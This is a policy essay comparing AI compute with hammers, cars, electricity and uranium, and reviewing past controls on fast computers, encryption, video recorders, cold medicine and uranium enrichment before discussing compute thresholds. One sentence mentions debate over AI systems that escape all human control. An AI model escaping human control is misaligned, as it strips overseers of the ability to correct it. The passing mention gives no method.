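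Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying that Chinese firms want Nvidia's chips because they are better and that these firms would do the same without them. Huang replied that people who can't have the better choice take the only one they have. Both statements can be true if the substitute is worse but usable. In that case a sale gives China something it would otherwise lack, and Huang accepted this ("of course we're going to send them compute"). He thinks the benefit to American industry is worth it. He may be right, but comparing chips to uranium or electricity can't show whether he is.

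### Ordinary tools and the rules people drew from them

Members of the public, as well as lobbyists, compare AI with simple tools. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's metaphors for AI, gathered more than 12,000 answers from Americans about what AI is like, and hammers were among the tools they named. No single person came up with the comparisons to hammers, knives and cars, but some early uses are instructive because people were often defending something quite different from a rule about AI.

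The knife argument is about two thousand years old. In one of his letters, the Roman philosopher Seneca reports the claim that a sword kills nobody, since it is only the killer's weapon. The claim was used to defend wealth by arguing that riches likewise harm no one. Seneca preferred the answer of an earlier Stoic, Posidonius, that riches do nothing themselves but cause harm by spurring people to do it. People make a similar reply when they worry that cheap access to a capable model will tempt some users into harm they would not otherwise have done.

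In a 2012 talk on education, Noam Chomsky said that the same hammer can build a house or crush a skull. He was talking about computers in schools and drew no conclusion about the law. As an argument against regulation, the comparison fits a consumer GPU fairly well but a large data centre badly, because very few people own a data centre and it has no everyday substitute. Some places also regulate simple tools. Shops in the United Kingdom, for example, may not sell most kinds of knife to anyone under 18, and few people think this threatens ordinary uses such as cooking.

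Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made a more careful argument in June 2024 while opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed it that September. Ng wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for harmful uses, he argued, they would close down or make only motors too small to be useful. He argued that governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone.

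The comparison with motors depends on two facts. The maker can't see or stop what happens after the sale, and a second company builds the bomb or the dialysis machine and can be held responsible for it. A chip designer is often in much the same position as the motor maker, but a cloud provider can still cut a customer off. And when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a crime, there may be no second company to regulate. The comparison is therefore a decent argument against holding Nvidia liable for everything its chips are used for, but a poor one against putting duties on data centres. Motors are also subject to some control, since nuclear export lists include special motor parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

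Ng is also well known for the slogan that AI is the new electricity, which he was using by 2017. He meant that AI would change every industry, much as electricity had. The slogan implies nothing about how strictly to regulate AI or electricity.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that regulating AI out of fear of superhuman intelligence was like regulating transatlantic flights at near the speed of sound in 1925, before the jet engine was in use. He wanted governments to leave research and development alone. Officials in 1925 would surely have written bad rules for jets. But the United States passed a law in 1926 to license pilots and certify aircraft, so it had decades of experience regulating aviation when jet airliners arrived. The comparison also applies only if the dangerous machine does not yet exist. People can still argue about whether systems that escape all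 human control exist, but AI that finds security flaws in bulk has existed since Mythos Preview, if not before.

Cars are useful to nearly everyone, and people who oppose restrictions point out that societies keep them even though they kill. Another commenter on the Tom's Hardware article compared Nvidia's AI chips with cars for the opposite purpose, saying that both need expensive infrastructure, harm the environment and can serve terrorists. Huang told Patel that Nvidia was "not a car", because programmers don't switch chips as easily as drivers switch brands. These comparisons concern different properties, so a conclusion about one property doesn't apply to the others.

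Cars, aircraft and electricity are odd examples to use against regulating AI, because all three are extensively regulated. Drivers need licences and insurance, and carmakers have to meet crash standards. Aviation authorities certify every type of airliner before it carries passengers. Power companies need permits for their plants, and electricians have to follow wiring codes. But most of these rules are meant to prevent accidents, pollution and monopoly prices, so they aren't direct precedents for a rule against deliberate misuse.

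### What researchers do with the nuclear analogy

Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology much more carefully than public speakers do. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Some cover the 1940s, when physicists and politicians first tried to control the atom. Others cover deterrence, international agencies and treaties, or the safety regulation of power plants. The works on power plant safety treat AI as more like a reactor than a bomb, and recommend ordinary measures such as accident reporting, outside audits and clear liability rules.

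People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually note that both are dual use, came out of scientific breakthroughs, give states a strategic advantage and could do enormous harm. There are at least as many differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is hard to monitor. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. In a chart, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "has not yet caused mass deaths".

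Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful despite such differences, because researchers mostly don't use it to copy nuclear policy. They borrow vocabulary, as when one group adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. They also look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead and rejected it. An AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage might well fail for the same reason. The plan also makes discussing equally drastic measures for compute seem less eccentric, since it shows that serious people once proposed giving up national control of nuclear technology.

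This is a reasonable defence of the research, but not of Amodei's remark or Patel's question. A loose resemblance is enough for finding ideas in nuclear history, but concluding that a government should refuse to sell chips requires a close resemblance in the properties that make refusal sensible.

Hatz reports the limits that Sastry and colleagues saw in their own comparison of compute with uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium. A developer can also release a trained model's weights, and controlling the hardware may achieve little after that. Nuclear technology has no close equivalent, because a country with a bomb design still needs material for each bomb it builds.

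AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and rejects the whole model, for three reasons. The first is that AI has uses in every industry, whereas the most politically important use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI might help a country build terrible weapons, but so would having more people with physics doctorates, and governments don't regulate degrees like weapons. This is a good objection to any argument that treats every contribution to a weapon as if it were the weapon, but it doesn't show that the most specialised contributions should be free of control.

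The article also argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, other countries can eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. These points are true, but the article overstates the contrast. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the difficult part is enriching it, an industrial skill that a determined country can learn, as Pakistan and North Korea did. In that respect, the factories that make advanced chips look similar to enrichment plants.

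The most useful objection is that nuclear weapons and AI differ in the strategic advantage they give. Even one old nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like engines or machine guns, where somewhat better ones give a somewhat greater advantage. A control that keeps a country just short of its first bomb therefore succeeds completely, but one that leaves it with a third less compute succeeds only partly. According to AI Frontiers, export controls gain time, and a government needs a plan for using it. This is a strong case against expecting too much from chip controls, though the delay can still be worthwhile.

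The article instead recommends models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the body that sets international aviation standards. These models involve strict regulation. For example, the FDA must approve new drugs before they go on sale, which is a tougher requirement than most proposals for AI compute.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, from a security research centre at Stanford, also warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could lead policymakers back to the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Huang accused Patel of much the same thinking. The criticism is fair against anyone who argues that a single shipment of chips would lose everything, but Patel said only that more compute would help somewhat.

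### Fifty-five analogies, or none

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns that go with each. People who call AI a tool tend to ask whether it is reliable. Those who call it "the new electricity" tend to ask who benefits and what happens to wages, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons tend to ask about rival states and proliferation. Maas doesn't choose a best analogy, and thinks an analogy can only be more or less suitable for a given purpose.

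Maas's discussion of AI as a "product" shows how an analogy can mislead a regulator. The comparison is convenient because product safety law already exists, but that law deals with goods on the market, so it can miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's work, adds that some harms to fundamental rights don't look like consumer harms.

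Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sorts such language into 49 categories, which he derived from 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. One of his examples is the AI "race", which draws attention to speed and away from safety. Readers can use a catalogue like this to see which considerations a speaker has left out, but not to tell whether the speaker is right.

Nearly all of Maas's 55 entries describe AI systems, while a restriction on compute applies to hardware, and it is easy to shift from discussing one to discussing the other. In Davos, Amodei explained the danger of selling chips by asking people to imagine a country with 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner. That describes future models running in very large numbers. How much a particular shipment of chips would contribute to this is a separate question that can be answered.

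Some critics would give up analogies altogether. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) discusses "stochastic parrot", a phrase for language models that string words together by probability, without regard to meaning. The blog post accepts that the phrase is literally true of how developers train a model, since they reward it for predicting text, but argues that it is misleading about what the finished model can do. Critics also complain that people choose analogies for the feelings they arouse. A speaker can mention uranium to alarm an audience about chips, or electricity to calm it, without having measured anything.

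The usual reply is that people can't think about new things without comparing them to old ones. An open comparison at least lets others see the assumptions behind it, while a person who claims to avoid analogies may still have one in mind. Both sides have a point. Comparisons are useful for explaining an idea or suggesting what to look into, but when making a decision it's better to discuss the properties themselves. Comparing a gaming card to a hammer adds nothing once someone has established that the card does little harm by itself, is hard to trace and has many substitutes.

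### Whether comparisons change people's minds

Bad comparisons matter more if they affect people's opinions. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest experiment to a test of this, a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could end humanity, and others read both or neither. All participants then gave their views on developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, which the researchers combined into a score for support from 0 to 4.

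Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but the gap was wider when the pictures matched the tone of the sentences. Support was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Siri and Alexa, and 2.22 among those who saw the frightening one with menacing film robots.

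In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think", affects readers' views. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages of fairly neutral material written with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference to their views on matters such as job losses and human control. A separate group of 97 people read warnings about AI, including a suggestion that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. But the warnings contained a lot of other material, so the nuclear comparison may not have caused the shift. The survey also didn't ask about support for regulation.

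FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) asked about regulatory proposals, such as a federal department for AI, in three experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants read short messages, some of which described AI as "amplifying" or "echoing" society's biases. One version of the echo message, which also mentioned powerful interests, raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with people who read nothing. However, the effects in the institute's methods supplement concern only what people understood about AI, not which policies they supported.

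Research on crime has measured policy preferences more directly, with mixed results. Maas describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher law enforcement than people who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups favoured enforcement. In the first experiment of a follow-up, *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, the metaphor made no difference, and reading about crime moved participants towards enforcement whichever version they saw. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* then found the effect again in two experiments and offered an explanation for the earlier failure to find it.

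Familiarity with the subject may also matter. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* cites earlier research in which factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike if its description said that "Paul" was waiting patiently. A later study of technology students didn't find this effect.

A few words in a survey therefore seem to have a small effect at most. Hearing the same comparison for years might have a larger effect, as might a single comparison that impresses an influential senator. None of these experiments tested the hammer comparison against the uranium one, so we can't infer from them how much either would change support for limits on compute.

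### Six things side by side

The table compares the relevant properties. Each row describes one unit, such as a single hammer, a household's grid connection or a whole enrichment plant. Prices and numbers of owners are rough. A data centre with 100 megawatts of IT power would have the computing capacity of about 80,000 to 120,000 H100s if it had as much capacity per megawatt as the largest known sites. That many H100s would have cost around $3 billion to $4 billion at their release price, excluding buildings and cooling.

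A large data centre resembles a uranium enrichment plant in price and in how few organisations own one, but it is harder to hide. A consumer GPU is much closer to a hammer. People have seen what cars and atomic bombs can do, but the worst harm that one data centre could do can still only be forecast. The argument for restriction depends mostly on that forecast.

| One unit | Price | Owners or users | Worst harm from one unit | Ease of detection | Substitutes |
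|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | $10 to $50 | Probably billions | A few deaths | Practically impossible to trace | Any heavy object |
| Car | $10,000 to $50,000 for most new models | More than a billion vehicles | Dozens of deaths, as when a driver killed 35 people in Zhuhai, China, in 2024 | Easy: number plates and registers | Vans, lorries |
| Grid electricity (household connection) | Often $50 to $200 a month in rich countries | More than 7 billion people | A fatal shock or a house fire | Easy: the supplier meters it | Generators, solar panels with batteries |
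| Uranium enrichment plant | Billions of dollars at commercial scale | Roughly a dozen countries | Material for bombs that could each kill 100,000 people or more | Large plants are visible; small ones have stayed secret for years | Plutonium from reactors |
| Consumer GPU | A few hundred to a few thousand dollars | Hundreds of millions | Help with fraud, malware or a toxic molecule, using a small model | Very hard once sold | Other cards, laptops, rented chips |
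| 100-megawatt AI data centre | Roughly $3 billion to $5 billion | Probably a few dozen companies | Disputed: from large-scale hacking to help with a mass-casualty weapon | Easy to see from space; hard to tell what it is computing | Several smaller sites, rented chips abroad, more chips of an older type |

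## Checking the record of earlier restrictions on dual-use goods

Governments have restricted dual-use goods before, and the results of those restrictions are better evidence than a comparison of computing power with uranium or hammers. In each case it helps to know what governments controlled and at what quantity, how much lawful use the good had, what the control achieved, and why it lasted or ended. The video recorder case is a little different because a court refused to impose a restriction.

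### Fast computers and a games console

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export fast computers to many countries, because engineers can use them to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, some 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. A computer for tier 3 needed a licence if it was faster than these limits:

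| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold from 1993 to 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors. That is a doubling about every ten months.

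Desktop machines kept crossing the limits because each limit was a fixed number and ordinary processors kept getting faster. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in October of that year a single Motorola G4 processor, which Apple sold in the Power Mac G4 desktop, reached 2,469 MTOPS and a single AMD Athlon reached 2,130. The limit for military buyers was still 2,000, and exporters also had to notify the government before sending anything above that speed to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Manufacturers were also putting several processors into one machine, which multiplied the machine's MTOPS score.

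Officials responded by setting new limits just above what the industry expected to sell soon. In August 2000 they chose 28,000 MTOPS because eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS were about to become common. In 1999 the White House told Congress that the newly freed computers could help to design advanced aircraft and anti-submarine sensors, and that it was freeing them only because they were so widely available. In the earlier inequality, the share of harm a licence could prevent (e) had fallen, while the expected harm (M) had not.

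Buyers could also link slower machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control on individual machines ineffective, because people had used ordinary parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and the Defense Department concluded in 2001 that they did not match a single powerful machine.

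The January 2002 increase also casts doubt on the claim that limits rose only because technology had outpaced them. The White House justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. A coalition of computer companies had written to ask for a higher limit, and officials had then relied on what the industry told them.

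The controls seem to have blocked few sales. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved 4,092 fast computers for tier 3, and only 141 (3.4%) needed a licence. Needing one was a sign of a possible link to the military or to weapons programmes. In 2001 the government approved 15 of the 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, though nobody knows how many buyers never applied. Enforcement was also weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) mentions 17 computers exported illegally, and by 2002 American officials had a backlog of more than 700 checks on how buyers were using their machines, largely because China decided when inspectors could visit. The United States replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006 and kept a much higher limit for the most powerful computers.

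In 2000 Japan applied export controls to a games console, Sony's PlayStation 2. Parts of it resembled a small supercomputer and processed images fast enough to raise fears about missile guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Exporters needed approval for any shipment worth more than 50,000 yen. One console cost 39,800 yen, the website Make Tech Easier notes, so a traveller could take one abroad without approval but needed it for two. Sony shipped 1.4 million consoles in the first month, mostly to people who wanted to play games. It already had permission to export to Europe and the United States, and told reporters that the rule meant little more than extra paperwork, according to Widescreen Review. The trade minister called the console "a general-purpose product", and Hong (2000) reported within days, in *Loosened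 Controls*, that the ministry was simplifying the procedure.

The fear that game consoles could be put to military use had some basis. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles. But it bought those consoles in bulk, and a rule that applies even to a tourist carrying two consoles is a poor way to find bulk orders.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States long treated encryption software as a munition, because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide their plans. Americans could use any encryption at home but needed a licence to export it. "Export" came to include posting a program on the internet where foreigners could download it.

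The limit was on key length, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed only 40-bit keys for commercial exports. From late 1996 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way of recovering the keys, which would let the police read messages. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that private buyers could have keys of any length after a technical review, except in seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put the new policy into force in January 2000.

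Lawful use of encryption was large and growing fast, since banks and online shops need it to protect payments. Outsiders can't easily judge what the controls achieved, because intelligence agencies don't publish which messages they read. The harms are easier to see. In July 1998 a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, so criminals with money could have done the same to the permitted exports. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak "export-grade" keys that programmers had never removed.

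Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995. He had asked whether he could publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, and the State Department had replied that he needed a licence, at first even for his academic paper. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges ruled for him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express scientific ideas. They also found that the licensing rules restrained this expression before publication, gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no court review. The majority stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

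The court withdrew this ruling that September to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, though people often cite it as proof that code is speech. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he no longer had standing to sue. Another appeals court did hold in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code. The litigation probably hastened the end of the controls, but so did the ease of copying a program and pressure from software companies, which were losing sales to foreign rivals.

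The reasoning in Bernstein would do little to protect AI hardware. The judges contrasted the encryption rules with a law requiring building permits, which they considered too blunt to be much use to a censor. A halt to building data centres looks much more like the permit law. A rule against publishing a model's code would be a harder case.

### The video recorder

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They wanted damages and an order that Sony either stop selling the recorder or make it unable to record copyrighted programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for buyers' infringements if the product is capable of substantial lawful use.

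The lawful use was easy to show. Most owners recorded a programme to watch it once at a later time, and the justices considered this fair use. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used their machines for this at least half the time. Sports accounted for 7.3% of all Betamax use, and the big leagues did not object to the recording. The studios could not prove that they had lost anything or were likely to. By the late 1980s they were earning more from videotapes than from cinema tickets.

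With so much lawful use and so little proven harm, the studios would have lost under almost any legal test, so the case is weak evidence about goods that might help to kill people. The rule is also narrower than people sometimes suggest, because it concerns copyright and limits what courts may do when Congress has given them no instructions. The justices said Congress was the right body to adjust copyright to new machines, and in 1992 Congress required digital audio recorders to limit repeated copying.

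The rule also does not protect a seller who encourages the unlawful use. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes how Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost on this ground in 2005. The justices had also noted in 1984 that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale, which suggested that a company with a continuing relationship might be treated differently. The Court largely ruled this out in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers after repeated warnings that they were downloading music illegally, and a jury had awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. The Court reversed the verdict because a provider that knows about infringement is liable only if it also encourages it or offers a service tailored to it.

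A company that rents out AI chips could cite Cox if a copyright owner sued it over its customers' actions, but neither case would exempt it from an Act of Congress requiring it to check their identities.

### Cold medicine and fertiliser

Pseudoephedrine clears a blocked nose, but illegal drug makers can also turn it into methamphetamine. American authorities have tried to control it and similar ingredients at both suppliers and shops.

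In 1995 federal agents shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients for the illegal methamphetamine trade. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, but there was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other measures had nearly done so within eighteen. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients, in a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, and a new chip factory takes far longer to set up than a new source of drug ingredients.

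States later limited sales of pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine ingredient, in shops. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states that adopted limits at different times, and estimated that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. They found no evidence that the wider market for the drug changed. In 2006 a federal law moved pseudoephedrine behind the counter nationwide, limited each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and required a register of buyers' names. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker describe a large disruption to American production. But producers in Mexico filled the gap, and when Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to other ingredients. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide choice of substitute chemicals among the reasons synthetic drugs are so hard to police. Researchers have evaluated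 37 measures against drug ingredients, most of them American, and found 14 effective and 23 ineffective.

To buy pseudoephedrine, people with colds have to ask a pharmacist and show identification, which seems a small burden. The rule also led many manufacturers to replace pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine so they could keep their products on open shelves. In 2023 the government's expert advisers concluded unanimously that phenylephrine tablets don't work. Partly because of the rule, millions of people with no interest in illegal drugs spent years buying an ineffective medicine.

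The evidence on fertiliser controls is more limited. The European Union bars ordinary consumers from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate, but farmers can still get it. When the authorities restricted it in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, the IRA learned to make bombs from weaker fertilisers. Checks on buyers can also fail. Before his attack on Oslo in 2011, Anders Breivik rented a farm and ordered fertiliser by the tonne as a farmer. These examples show that attackers can switch materials or deceive sellers, but they don't show how many would-be attackers gave up.

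### Uranium enrichment

Under nuclear safeguards, a country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its enrichment plants and nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors verify the design of each plant, then weigh and sample the uranium that enters and leaves.

Much of the checking consists of accounting for uranium. To make one tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4% uranium-235, a plant whose waste contains 0.25% uranium-235 needs about 8.1 tonnes of natural uranium and produces about 7.1 tonnes of waste. If the totals don't match, the operator has to explain the difference. Inspectors rely on cameras and seals between visits, and the dust they wipe from surfaces can reveal whether anyone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. The IAEA aims to detect in time any diversion of a "significant quantity", which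 for highly enriched uranium is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Everyday nuclear products are largely outside this system. Safeguards agreements allow countries to exempt gram amounts of nuclear material in instruments. A smoke detector contains about 0.3 micrograms of americium, which comes from reactors. The manufacturer needs a licence, but an American household can own the detector without one. Doctors use technetium-99m, usually a product of uranium fission, in tens of millions of scans a year. Hospitals need a licence for radiation safety, but IAEA inspectors don't track the doses to patients.

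No country is known to have built a bomb with uranium from an enrichment plant under IAEA inspection. Countries that wanted one avoided the inspectors. Pakistan enriched uranium in plants outside the system, and Iraq worked in secret before 1991 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA afterwards sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Inspection also can't make a government stop enriching uranium. The IAEA reported for years that Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far beyond what its power reactor needed. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The system has still lasted for more than half a century, probably because there are few enrichment plants, governments own or license all of them, and hardly any private citizens notice the rules.

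### How far the cases support a general claim

| Good | What the limit applied to | Cost to ordinary users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers | Speed of one machine | Grew as desktops got faster | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years |
| PlayStation 2 | Value of a shipment | Some paperwork | Simplified within days |
| Encryption | Length of a key | Weaker security | Mostly gone by 2000 |
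| Video recorder | Every sale (proposed) | Loss of the machine or its main use | Court refused |
| Pseudoephedrine | Suppliers, then grams per buyer | Identification, worse medicine | Still in force; producers found substitutes |
| Uranium enrichment | Plants and their material | Almost none | Still in force; secret plants are the weak point |

Controls on everyday products mostly fared badly, and the one aimed at a few large facilities has lasted longest. The limits on pseudoephedrine, an everyday product, are an exception, and Americans have put up with them for twenty years. But how long a control lasts is a poor measure of how well it works. The pseudoephedrine limits have not shrunk the drug market much, while the 1995 action against suppliers had a dramatic effect that was over in months.

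The computer limits are the closest precedent for restricting AI compute, though they don't fit neatly into either group. They began as a control on large, rare machines and unintentionally became a control on desktops, because the threshold stayed fixed while computers improved. A compute threshold set today could also come to cover ordinary machines. A more specific warning is that a limit on each machine misses a buyer who connects many smaller ones, and developers already train large AI models by connecting many chips.

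Politics may explain the results just as well as the choice of target does. Computer and software companies had a lot to gain from exports and lobbied hard, while the enrichment industry is small and has few private customers. AI companies are much richer than the computer makers of 1999 were, so a rule aimed only at their largest facilities could still meet the kind of opposition that weakened the MTOPS limits.

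Six cases are also very few, and these are well known partly because their outcomes make good stories. The computer and encryption controls came from the same government in the same decade, so they hardly count as independent. Choosing different cases could change the conclusion. In 1998 the United Kingdom limited ordinary shops to selling paracetamol in packs of 16 tablets, and over the next decade deaths from paracetamol overdoses were about 40% lower than the earlier trend implied. This quantity limit on an everyday product worked well, probably because many overdoses are impulsive. Such a limit is unlikely to deter a state or criminal group that plans for months.

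A few cases are enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Safeguards on uranium enrichment show that dual-use goods can be controlled, and the Power Mac shows that a limit written for supercomputers can end up covering consumer products. But we can't tell from these cases how often controls on large facilities succeed, because nobody has compiled a full list of such controls, including the forgotten ones, and counted the successes.

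## Drawing the line between a consumer product and a large facility

The MTOPS limits of the 1990s came to cover desktop computers partly because they measured the speed of a single machine. A law on AI compute could use a similar unit, or it could measure the number of connected chips, the operations in a training run, a site's electrical power or spending. The choice of unit largely determines whether a rule affects people with gaming cards or only the owners of very large clusters.

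### What each unit catches and misses

American export rules score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Officials can calculate the score from a specification sheet before anyone ships the chip. But like the MTOPS limits, the score doesn't reflect how many chips a buyer connects.

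A limit on connected chips deals with that problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a computing cluster as machines linked at over 100 gigabits a second that could together do at least 10²⁰ operations a second (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in the AGORA database of AI laws). That takes about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if one counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Either number is far more than any gamer owns. But a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting a training run between separate clusters, and a cluster that only served chatbot users would still have met the definition if it was capable of training.

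A threshold in total FLOP applies to a training run, regardless of the hardware used or how long the run takes. It does not cover inference. It also usually counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, even though the 8-bit operation is less work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no government has an independent technical way to check a developer's count, so regulators depend on what the developer reports.

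Megawatts are easier for outsiders to check, but many things besides AI use electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. A limit in megawatts would also cover the larger mines unless the law specified what the site was for.

Training cost is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it changes with the price of computing. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A run of that size takes about 69 million hours on H100 chips. The bill would have covered the run at a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $139 million, but at $1.40 an hour the same run would cost $97 million and would not have been covered.

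### How long a training run takes

The length of a run is its total FLOP divided by the speed of the hardware. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 years.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card released in 2025, does about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the same precision, roughly a fifth as many as an H100. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout. The power figures for groups of chips use Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

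| Hardware | Power | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 0.6 kilowatts | 3,800 years | 38,000 years |
| One H100 | 1 kilowatt | 790 years | 7,900 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days |

By this arithmetic, about 48,000 gaming cards would match 10,000 H100s, but in practice they would perform much worse. A 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and it lacks the H100's fast direct links to other chips, so the cards would spend far more time waiting for data from one another. Nobody is going to train a frontier model at home, and a well-funded company would have little reason to try it with gaming cards.

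Computing capacity converts only approximately to power, because some chips need more power than others for the same capacity. By Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene need a little over 8 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, while New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's chips, needs almost 13. One American moratorium bill sets its threshold at 20 megawatts. A site with that much power for its computing equipment could finish a 10²⁶ run in roughly four to six months. Colossus 2 could do it in about two days if its owner used the whole site.

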